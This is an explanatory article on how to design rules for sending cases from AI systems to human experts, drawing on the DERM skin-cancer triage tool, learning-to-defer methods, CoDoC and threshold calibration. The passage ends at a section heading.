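# Designing escalation and handoff rules between AI systems and human experts

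## What is an escalation rule, and when does handing a case over help?

An escalation rule sets which cases an AI system settles by itself and which go to a human expert. Organisations write these rules when they have more cases than their experts can handle and trust the system with some of them but not all. The cases may be bank alerts, loan applications or, as in the example that follows, photographs of moles.

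UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from general practitioners. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. These figures come from *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), published by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use. The document covers DERM, a program from the company Skin Analytics that sorts the urgent referrals. A member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM labels the image. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist studies the case and decides what to do. In May 2025 NICE allowed hospitals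 to use DERM for three years while they and the company gather more evidence, and it left that recommendation unchanged at its March 2026 review.

### The basic terms, with numbers

Escalation means sending a case to someone with more expertise or authority instead of settling it at the present level. A handoff is the transfer of the case, the information that goes with it, and responsibility for the decision. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that the AI system DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. The department handled 711 handoffs in three months, in which the lesion went straight to a dermatologist's clinic with DERM's suggested diagnosis attached. These suggestions were often wrong. Dermatologists biopsied 318 of the lesions, and DERM's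 exact diagnosis matched the laboratory's in 28.6% of them, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists' own. Deferral refers more narrowly to a model leaving a case to an expert, such as when it passes on the 10% of images with its least certain predictions.

Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 lesions. The base rate is the share of cases that are cancer, here 6%, or 60 lesions. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the system flags. It is 97% in the company's NHS data, so DERM flags 58 of the 60 and misses 2. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that the system clears. It is 42% in the company's economic model, so DERM clears 395 of the 940 harmless lesions and flags the other 545. The dermatologist therefore receives 603 cases, 58 of them cancers. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are cancer, here about 10%. Coverage is the share of cases the system settles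 without an expert, here 397 of the 1,000, or just under 40%.

DERM cannot assess about a quarter of urgent referrals, so it settles only roughly 30% of the whole queue. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives the same figure for expected discharges. But two other studies that NICE considered found a specificity of about 73%. At that specificity, with the same sensitivity and the same patients, DERM would settle 69% of the lesions it can assess.

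Positive predictive value varies even more than coverage does, because it depends on the base rate. Earnshaw and colleagues report 46.5% for DERM, nearly five times the figure calculated above, even though its specificity in their study was only 21%. They counted only lesions already judged worth a biopsy, and about four in ten of those were cancer. A positive predictive value from one clinic is therefore a poor guide to the value at another unless the two see similar patients.

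A threshold is the score at which a case changes from settled to escalated. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion with a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being melanoma. With a threshold of 5% for melanoma, the case goes to a dermatologist, even though the lesion is far more likely to be harmless. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that it gets 90% of the cases it scores at 90% right. Average confidence can match average accuracy even when a model is poorly calibrated. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) estimated the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, from its escalation choices. The average was 80%, close to the model's actual accuracy of 78%. But the estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loan applications to 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia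 comments, and a threshold on such a score would escalate the wrong cases in both groups.

### What sets off an escalation

Low confidence is the obvious trigger, since most models already produce some kind of confidence score. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* simulated this kind of rule with a model that was right on 92.4% of all images. When the rule referred the 10% with the most uncertain predictions, accuracy on the rest rose to 95.1%, and at 20% referred it rose to 98.2%. These gains cover only the images the model kept. The overall accuracy and the accuracy at 10% referral imply that the model was right on about 68% of the first 10% referred. A dermatologist who gets 65% of those images right would therefore make the overall result worse, however good that dermatologist is on ordinary ones.

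Other escalations depend on the category of the case, whatever its score. An organisation may escalate a whole category because the stakes are high, nobody can undo the outcome, the law requires a person to decide, or it has no good reason to trust the score. DERM does not assess lesions on the palms, the soles or the mucous membranes, and NICE requires a health professional to review every case in which the patient has black or brown skin. The company's data showed no missed cancers in that group, but the data were limited. One of the main studies included no people with black skin, and in another they made up 1% of participants. High stakes can also override a likely diagnosis. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, describes two test letters about a suddenly swollen joint that suggested crystal arthritis, a group of diseases that includes gout.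 The specialists still graded both as emergencies because nobody had yet ruled out an infected joint.

A person can also ask for a case to be escalated. Patients must give informed consent before DERM analyses their images, and those who decline go to a human assessor. Patients who get a benign result are advised to return if the lesion changes, which gives them a second chance to escalate. Experts can ask for human review too. NHS England suggests that a hospital new to DERM start by having a clinician read each case a second time, and move to autonomous use once local staff are confident in how it works. A request doesn't depend on a calibrated score or a list of categories, so it is a useful backstop when both are wrong. But someone has to know there is a reason to ask, and a patient wrongly given the all-clear often doesn't.

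### The condition for a useful handoff

A handoff helps when the expert beats the model on the cases handed over by more than the review costs. Write *e* for the expert's accuracy on those cases, *m* for the model's accuracy on the same cases, *W* for the cost of a wrong decision and *R* for the cost of one review. The condition is

(*e* − *m*) × *W* > *R*.

Suppose a review costs £17, which is what Skin Analytics charges for a second reading by its own dermatologist. If a mistake costs £1,000, the expert has to be right on at least 1.7 more cases in every hundred than the model. If a mistake costs £50, the margin is 34 cases in every hundred, and few experts will manage that. (The ratio of the two costs also fixes where the threshold should sit.)

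In practice the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious, so whether an expert "beats the model" depends on how much each mistake matters. On the biopsied lesions that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, DERM caught 95.3% of the cancers and the dermatologists' first-listed diagnosis caught 88.5%. DERM correctly cleared only 21% of the harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 61%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dermatologists, who had been suspicious enough to order every one of those biopsies. Still, the results favor DERM if only missed cancers matter, and the dermatologists if the main concern is a shortage of clinic appointments.

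At the same hospital, independent dermatologists checked 311 of DERM's assessments before anyone discharged the patient. They sent 80 patients to clinic, 35 had biopsies, and 4 had cancers that DERM had called benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, the only one of the two types that NICE counts as high-risk. At £17 a reading, the checks cost about £1,300 for each cancer found, not counting the clinic visits and biopsies. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature, but NICE and NHS England permit it. Four cancers are too few to settle the disagreement, which also depends partly on dermatologists' capacity. In one study that NICE cites, the second reader overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed, which takes up much of the time the program was meant to save.

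Measuring *e* is hard because experts disagree with one another. Roberts had four rheumatologists sort 20 constructed referral letters into five levels of urgency. Pairs of them chose the same level 68% of the time, and all four agreed on half of the letters. The best of 23 language models matched the agreed answer on 18 of the 20, although some models rated patients as less urgent than the specialists did. In a larger study of real referrals, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, the human reviewers who set the reference standard agreed on about 80% of cases. When there is no biopsy or later outcome to show who was right, part of any measured gap between expert and model is disagreement among experts.

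The condition can hold for one group of cases and fail for another, even with the same people and an equally accurate model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind by Cabrera and colleagues. Participants from one pool of online workers used the same interface to judge whether hotel reviews were fake and to identify birds in photographs.

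| Accuracy | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person who sees the model's prediction | 69% | 90% |
| Person with prediction, compared with model alone | −4 points | +17 points |

Handing every hotel review to a person would have lowered accuracy by 18 points compared with using the model alone, so it would not have helped even if the person's work were free. Handing over every bird classification would have raised accuracy by 8 points. Showing people the model's prediction reduced the loss on hotel reviews and more than doubled the gain on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the model.

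### What the pooled experiments found

Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either alone. This is a stricter standard than requiring only that the person do better with the AI than without it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) explain in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* why the weaker standard is not enough. A person who is less accurate than the model can meet it by copying the model's answers, and then it is unclear why the person is needed, apart from legal or ethical reasons.

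Vaccaro and colleagues applied both standards to 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, which yielded 370 effects. They measured results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of human or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. The combination outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

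This is strong evidence that adding a person does not automatically help, but weaker evidence about escalation rules. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's output, whereas an escalation rule lets the AI decide some cases alone. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to human and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with either benefit or harm. The studies also mostly measured average performance, and an organisation may reasonably accept a worse average if its experts prevent a few disastrous errors.

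The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. They covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of human or AI alone, though only 171 effects allowed the second comparison. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

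Results in healthcare look similar. In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected, as reported by Qian (2026) in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. In those that also tested the AI alone, the combination did not always perform best. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, gives more favorable results, with most studies reporting benefits. But those studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

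One objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 told participants whether they had been right. When people received AI explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the two working alone. When they received both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, although the interval for that estimate includes zero and no study varied the feedback experimentally. It is still plausible that feedback helps, and this matters for handoffs because a dermatologist who never hears the biopsy result cannot learn which of the model's suggestions to distrust.

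The syntheses differ on whether dividing the work between humans and AI helps. In the 2026 update, human-AI teams did better relative to the stronger partner alone in experiments where each handled different parts of a task than in experiments without such a division. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since these experiments may differ in other ways. According to Qian's summary, Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence. Most escalation rules produce a sequence, but a hospital can still have its specialist form an opinion before seeing the model's output. This might also limit automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

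## How does a model learn which cases to leave to an expert?

The condition for a useful handoff, (*e* − *m*) × *W* > *R*, applies to single cases as well as to groups. But nobody can measure *e* and *m* on a single case, where the expert and the model are each either right or wrong, so a deferral method has to estimate these probabilities from past cases. The simplest method estimates only *m*. More complete methods also estimate *e*, which requires a record of what the expert decided.

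### Deferring on low confidence alone

C. K. Chow worked out the simplest rule in papers of 1957 and 1970, starting with machines that recognise written characters. The machine can reject a character instead of naming it, for a fixed penalty *c*, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake. If its best guess is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for guessing and *c* for rejecting. The machine should therefore guess only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarise the rule this way in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If *c* is 0.2, for example, the threshold is 0.80.

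No rule beats this one if the probabilities are calibrated and the cost really is constant. The constant is the weak point. When a rejected case goes to a person, *c* has to cover that person's mistakes as well as their time, so it stays constant only if they are equally good at every case. Two cases are enough to show what happens when they are not:

| Chance of a right answer | Model | Expert | Threshold of 0.80 | Whoever is likelier to be right |
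|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 (expert decides) | 0.70 (model decides) |
| Case B | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.85 (model decides) | 0.99 (expert decides) |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.725 | 0.845 |

The threshold does worse here than the model or the expert would do alone. Moving it doesn't help much, because any threshold high enough to send B to the expert also sends A, which gives the expert's average of 0.795. Only a rule that compares the model with the expert reaches 0.845. The gain on case B still has to cover the cost of the review.

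### Bringing the expert into the training

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which takes the expert's record into account when training the model. The training loss counts the model's error on cases it answers and the expert's error on cases it passes on. The researchers proved that this reduces to ordinary rejection if the expert's error is the same on every case. They give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment but should still answer, because the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

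They tested this on records of US criminal defendants, using a model to predict reoffending. The decision-maker was a second program with extra information about violent reoffending. To imitate an inconsistent human, they flipped 30% of its decisions on defendants younger than average, which made it less accurate overall than the model it was meant to back up. The system learned to send it mostly older defendants, and the best versions beat both the model and the decision-maker. In the pooled experiments in Section 1, combinations usually fell short when the AI was the stronger partner. This simulation suggests that part of the shortfall is avoidable if the weaker partner gets the right cases, although a simulated weakness that depends only on age is easier to learn than a real one.

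Mozannar and Sontag derived the best possible rule for this setting. For a case *x*, let *e*(*x*) be the chance that the expert is right and *m*(*x*) the highest probability that any class deserves given the model's inputs. The system should defer when

*e*(*x*) − *R*/*W* ≥ *m*(*x*).

This is the handoff condition again, divided by *W* and applied to each case. They prove it assuming that reviews cost nothing, and note that a review cost is easy to add. The expert can outperform even a perfect model of the available data, because the expert may know things that aren't in the data.

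The obvious way to apply the rule is to train one model on the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare their confidence. But the task model is then fitted partly to cases it will never have to decide. Suppose a model can separate two diagnoses only with a straight line, and two patient groups need different lines. If the expert is perfect on the larger group, the model should fit only the smaller one, which requires training that takes the expert into account. In 200 simulations of roughly this kind, Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training beat the two-model method by 6.4 percentage points on average.

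Joint training helps less when the model is flexible and data are plentiful. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it gained about one percentage point with all 50,000 training images. With 2,000 images it gained nearly eight, reaching 70.1% compared with 62.3% without it. A hospital with few labelled cases therefore has more reason to train jointly than a company with millions.

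### The loss function, term by term

A loss function is the number that training tries to make small. Mozannar and Sontag's version needs only one change to an ordinary classifier, an extra output for "defer". A model with ten classes produces eleven scores, and a standard formula called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to one. The largest share decides what the system does. For each training case the loss is

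−log *p*(true label) − [expert right] × log *p*(defer).

The label term is the one ordinary classifiers use, and it is small when the model gives the correct class a large share. The deferral term counts only if the expert got the case right, because the bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When it counts, it falls as the share for "defer" grows. On cases the expert got wrong, only the label term remains, and raising the correct class's share leaves less for the others, including "defer", because the shares must add up to one. On cases the expert got right, the two terms trade off against each other, and over many similar cases the shares settle at values that reflect both probabilities.

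At the settling point, each class's share is its true probability divided by 1 + *e*, and the share for "defer" is *e* divided by 1 + *e*. In case A the likeliest class gets 0.70/1.60, or 0.44, and "defer" gets 0.60/1.60, or 0.38, so the model answers. In case B the shares are 0.43 and 0.50, so the model defers. Because all the shares have the same divisor, picking the largest gives the same result as comparing *e* with *m* directly.

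Training minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. The number of mistakes changes in whole steps, so it can't be used to work out which small adjustment would help. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also yields the best possible decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent and that a multi-class version of Madras and colleagues' loss is not. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the inconsistent loss learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so the classifier looked better everywhere, including on classes where the simulated expert was perfect.

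Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it seems because it assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the early losses lack a more practical guarantee. Even when the chosen type of model can express an error-free division of labour, training with these losses may not find it.

A consistent loss also optimises only for what it includes. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the expert imitated ordinary people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Their method got 96.3% of images right, against 95.1% for the two-model comparison, but it deferred 48% of them instead of 21%. That is about 23 extra reviews for each extra right answer, or roughly £390 at the dermatologists' price of £17 a review. The experiment set the review cost at zero, so the loss did not discourage these extra reviews. The next section covers how to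 choose the costs. The rule also considers each case separately, without accounting for how many the expert has time to review, which fraud teams with a fixed number of analysts cannot ignore.

Dividing cases between a model and an expert can also make decisions less fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated fair expert. When the two-model method divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert, the gap was 0.45, and joint training did not do significantly better. Anyone who checks the model and the reviewers separately would miss this. Madras and colleagues address the problem by adding a fairness penalty to the whole system's loss function.

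### Why early losses gave impossible probabilities

The extra output is good for deciding whether to defer but a poor guide to the expert's reliability. Dividing the share for "defer" by one minus that share gives the expert's chance of being right. In case B this is 0.4975/0.5025, or 0.99, the correct value. But softmax does not keep the share below one half, and a share of 0.6 would give an impossible probability of 1.5.

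In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was correct exceeded 1 on 39.4% of test images. Even when they capped the estimates at 1, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.6 percentage points, mostly because the estimates were too high.

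Their alternative, one-vs-all training, treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. One output estimates whether the image is a cat, another whether it is a dog, and the last whether the expert will be right. The estimated probability that the expert is right is now guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1, and the average gap fell to 3.0 points. The loss is still consistent, and accuracy was comparable or better across tasks that included skin lesions and hate speech. However, the class probabilities no longer add up to one, so the model gives a usable confidence for its top answer but not a full distribution.

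An organisation that only wants to choose the more accurate of two options can use inaccurate probabilities, as long as they rank the options correctly. It needs accurate probabilities if it subtracts a review cost from *e* or wants to tell a clinician how risky the deferred cases are.

### Deferral for a model nobody can retrain

Hospitals often buy diagnostic AI that regulation or the manufacturer's contract forbids them to change. Post-hoc deferral leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to use its output. In Madras and colleagues' version, the system answers "no" if the model's score is below a lower cut-off, answers "yes" if it is above an upper one, and defers to an expert if it is in between.

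Researchers at Google and DeepMind built a more careful version called CoDoC. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in July 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how the AI and the clinician compare at each score, and it defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better. It could handle cases A and B correctly by learning that the expert does better around 0.85 and the model around 0.70. It could not distinguish between two patients with the same score, even if the clinician were excellent on one and poor on the other, because it doesn't use the image.

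With few cancers to learn from, many cut-offs fit the past data equally well, and some will fail on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to deal with this. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred examples, though for a rare disease that can still mean many scans. The UK version learned its rule from 12,169 screening cases, including 243 cancers, and the team used another 48,586 cases to choose between versions.

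The main test covered 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% |
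| CoDoC with two readers, set for more detections | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for fewer false positives | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than two readers and a 66% cut in clinicians' workload. In their table, however, the false-positive rate falls from 3.9% to 3.1%, a drop of about 20%, which means about 200 fewer women recalled unnecessarily. The workload figure is consistent with the 1.4 readings saved per woman, since double reading with arbitration takes slightly more than two.

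The headline result omits the trade-offs at the other settings. When set to detect more cancers, CoDoC found about 14 more than the two readers but wrongly recalled about 250 more women. This counted as no worse on false positives because the study allowed a margin of five percentage points, which is generous when the starting rate is about 4%. The single-reader version used only 15% of that reader's usual workload. The preprint describes it as more accurate than double reading, but it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers.

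CoDoC also depends on how informative the product's score is. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial products. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the score could have made a significant difference, so a buyer would want to check whether a product's score is informative enough for deferral before building a workflow around it.

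All of these results come from historical records. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical" and say that it took place outside real clinical settings and that external partners were evaluating it further in 2023. The radiologists in the records had read an ordinary mix of mammograms. Under CoDoC they would mostly see scans on which the AI's score was inconclusive, and they would know it, so their accuracy could rise or fall. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for staging liver fibrosis, which reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92% in its test sets. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis, a difference that deferral can exploit.

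### Several experts, and experts the model has never met

With several experts, the model has a "defer" output for each one, and the loss has a matching deferral term. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Duy, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) includes consultation fees in these terms. If a consultation costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the paper rescales the costs so that consulting an expert costs 1 when the expert is wrong and 0.09 when the expert is right. Each expert's deferral term has a weight of one minus that cost, so training favours deferring to experts who are accurate and cheap.

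This works only for experts whose decisions the model saw in training, and hospital staff change often. L2D-Pop, a method Tailor and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the model a short list of an expert's past decisions along with the new case. The model learns to use such lists during training, so it can assess a new expert without retraining. But training still requires a large number of labelled decisions from many experts.

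Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tried to use far fewer expert labels. They first train a model on a handful of examples to predict whether a given expert would label an image correctly. They use its predictions to fill in the missing expert decisions for the rest of the data, then train L2D-Pop on the result. They tested this with ten synthetic experts, each always right on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and always wrong on the other two, and gave the system 100 labels from each. A deliberately weak classifier scored 76.3% alone. With deferral, the system reached about 89%, compared with 85.8% for a version that ignored which expert was available. Half of the experts in the test were new to the system.

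In the same study, deferral lowered scores when each expert knew only two classes. The version that ignored the expert's identity scored 11.8 points below the classifier alone, and the two L2D-Pop versions scored 0.9 and 3.6 points below it. With five known classes, L2D-Pop gained more than four points, while the identity-blind version still lost nearly four. Knowing who the expert is therefore matters most when experts are mediocre. These experts were unusually easy to learn, though, because each was perfectly predictable within a class. Ramgolam and colleagues say that their method needs a clean initial set of labels and that inconsistent errors in it can do disproportionate harm. Real doctors make inconsistent errors, so 100 labels may teach a model much less about them.

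### When the expert changes

Even a familiar expert's accuracy changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Ordinary learned deferral averages over such changes and sends the expert the same kinds of cases whatever the time. Mou and colleagues add a component that tracks the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right, and adjusts the "defer" output accordingly.

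The researchers simulated experts over sequences of 50 images, using the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 images. For the person whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session, tracking raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. For the other two, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar improvements, but with 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC, which measures how well the system ranks patients (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), rose from 0.792 to 0.836. That result deserves less weight because the researchers simulated the radiologist from a published fatigue study and exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

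Most of the benefit came from learning the usual daily pattern. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced performance on the image task by at most 0.36 points. A hospital might therefore get much of the gain from a timetable, without tracking how often each radiologist is right. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use such records to monitor staff. Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the pattern. But the system learns whether the expert was right only on cases it defers, so once it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot tell when they have recovered.

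One solution is to occasionally send an expert a case just to find out whether the expert gets it right. Duy and colleagues' system does this while experts come and go, and it learns only whether the option it chose was right. They tested it on 100,000 news stories in four categories, with three simulated experts whose availability and areas of knowledge shifted during the test. Its accuracy rose as it learned which experts to send cases to. Their general guarantee is that the average gap between the system and the best fixed rule keeps shrinking, but halving that gap can take eight times as many cases.

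The system also makes some choices at random in order to learn, which would rule it out in most clinics. In the news experiment, it made half of its choices at random for the first 400 stories, and still about 3% by the end. A random choice could send a story to an expert or assign it an arbitrary category. A hospital could use this method safely only if it limited the random choices to extra expert reviews, which would show how well the experts perform without giving any patient an arbitrary diagnosis.

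### Choosing what the expert gets to see

All the methods so far treat the expert's information as fixed, but a handoff also includes the information sent with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and an extra source of information together, with a penalty for using each. The same source may help one expert and add nothing for another, so an expert who looks worse without extra information can be the better choice when given the right document.

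A natural loss for choosing both an expert and an information source is inconsistent. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with an expensive source, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert with no source. But one version of the loss multiplies each expert's two costs, which gives 0.09 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so it picks the second. This penalizes the first expert for the expensive source, even though the right choice doesn't use it. Montreuil and colleagues' replacement estimates the cost of each pairing separately.

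The gains over a simpler consistent method were small. Average cost (errors plus fees) was 0.576 instead of 0.584 on a fact-checking task, and 0.253 instead of 0.258 on a fraud task. The "experts" in both tasks were programs, which process everything they receive. A busy fraud analyst may not open the attachment, so the organisation could pay for information that doesn't affect the decision.

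## Where should the threshold be set?

The deferral rule from Section 2 becomes a threshold once an organisation has put figures on its costs. Acting on a case costs (1 − *m*) × *W* on average, the chance of a mistake times its price. Escalating it costs *R* + (1 − *e*) × *W*, so acting is cheaper when

*m* > *e* − *R*/*W*.

With a perfect expert, *e* is 1 and the threshold is 1 − *R*/*W*, which is Chow's rule from the previous section. If a review costs 20 and a mistake costs 400, *R*/*W* is 0.05, and the system should act only when its chance of being right is above 0.95.

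### When the expert also makes mistakes

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the threshold for a fallible expert. The expert in the paper is a stronger language model that takes over from a weaker one, but the arithmetic is the same for a person.

| Expert's accuracy on escalated cases | Threshold | Expected cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 40 |
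| 85% | 0.80 | 80 |

The system should escalate fewer cases when the expert is less accurate. If the model has an 87% chance of getting a case right, acting costs 52 on average. Escalating the case to an expert who is right 95% of the time saves 12, but escalating it to one who is right 85% of the time costs 28 more than acting, because the organisation pays for a review and gets a slightly worse decision.

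Escalated cases are usually harder than average, so an organisation that uses its experts' overall accuracy for *e* will set the threshold too high. Shaikh's simulation left out this effect by fixing the stronger model's accuracy at 90% regardless of task difficulty. The combined system reached 96.0% accuracy, but Shaikh tells readers to give no weight to its lead over the stronger model alone, because that lead resulted from the fixed 90%.

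### What miscalibration costs

Suppose a model overstates its accuracy by five points on every case. With a threshold of 0.95, it acts on cases where its true chance of being right is only 0.90. On 1,000 cases spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.95, it makes about 75 mistakes, which cost 30,000. Reviewing them all would have cost 20,000. A model that understates its accuracy by five points never reports more than 0.95, so it escalates everything. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general result, that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. (Section 10 covers how language models perform against this formula.)

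Shaikh also shows that, at the cost-minimising threshold, the average excess cost is at most *W* times the average gap between the model's stated probability and the best estimate its signals allow. The worst cases occur when the model is confidently wrong. In the simulation, Shaikh gave some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failing tasks with these signals rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a manager who watched only that rate would have thought the system was improving.

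Good calibration is not enough either, because a model that reports 90% on every case and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no basis for choosing which cases to escalate. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It gets worse both when the probabilities are off and when they fail to separate the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

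The usual fix is to recalibrate the model on recent local data. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes how a hospital could do this without access to the model's internals. The hospital's data team would fit a simple correction to the model's scores using 6 to 12 months of local admissions, check it every quarter, and refit it when it drifts. Local data matter because, when a model is moved to a new site, its ranking of patients often stays more accurate than its probabilities. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model still ranked patients well at a new site (AUROC near 0.90) but predicted about 1.6 times as many events as occurred.

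The same thing happened in NHS breast screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report running Google's mammography system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on 2016 data. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold using the new data, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, although the system's ability to rank mammograms had not changed.

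Two weeks of data showed that recalls were too high, but not how many cancers a new threshold would miss. The whole deployment included only 73 screen-detected cancers, and the earlier retrospective study had needed 39 months of follow-up to find the cancers that were not detected at screening. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week, which make real drift hard to tell from noise.

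A single screening programme sometimes needs more than one threshold. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The best threshold on its 100-point scale was 16 for one make of machine, 30 for another and 37 for the third. Using separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% without reducing the total number of cancers detected. But on the Philips machine the system still caught only 27 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists caught 33. Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same few cancers, so these results may overstate the system's performance. The researchers suggest withdrawing the AI from some machines.

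### More cases than reviewers

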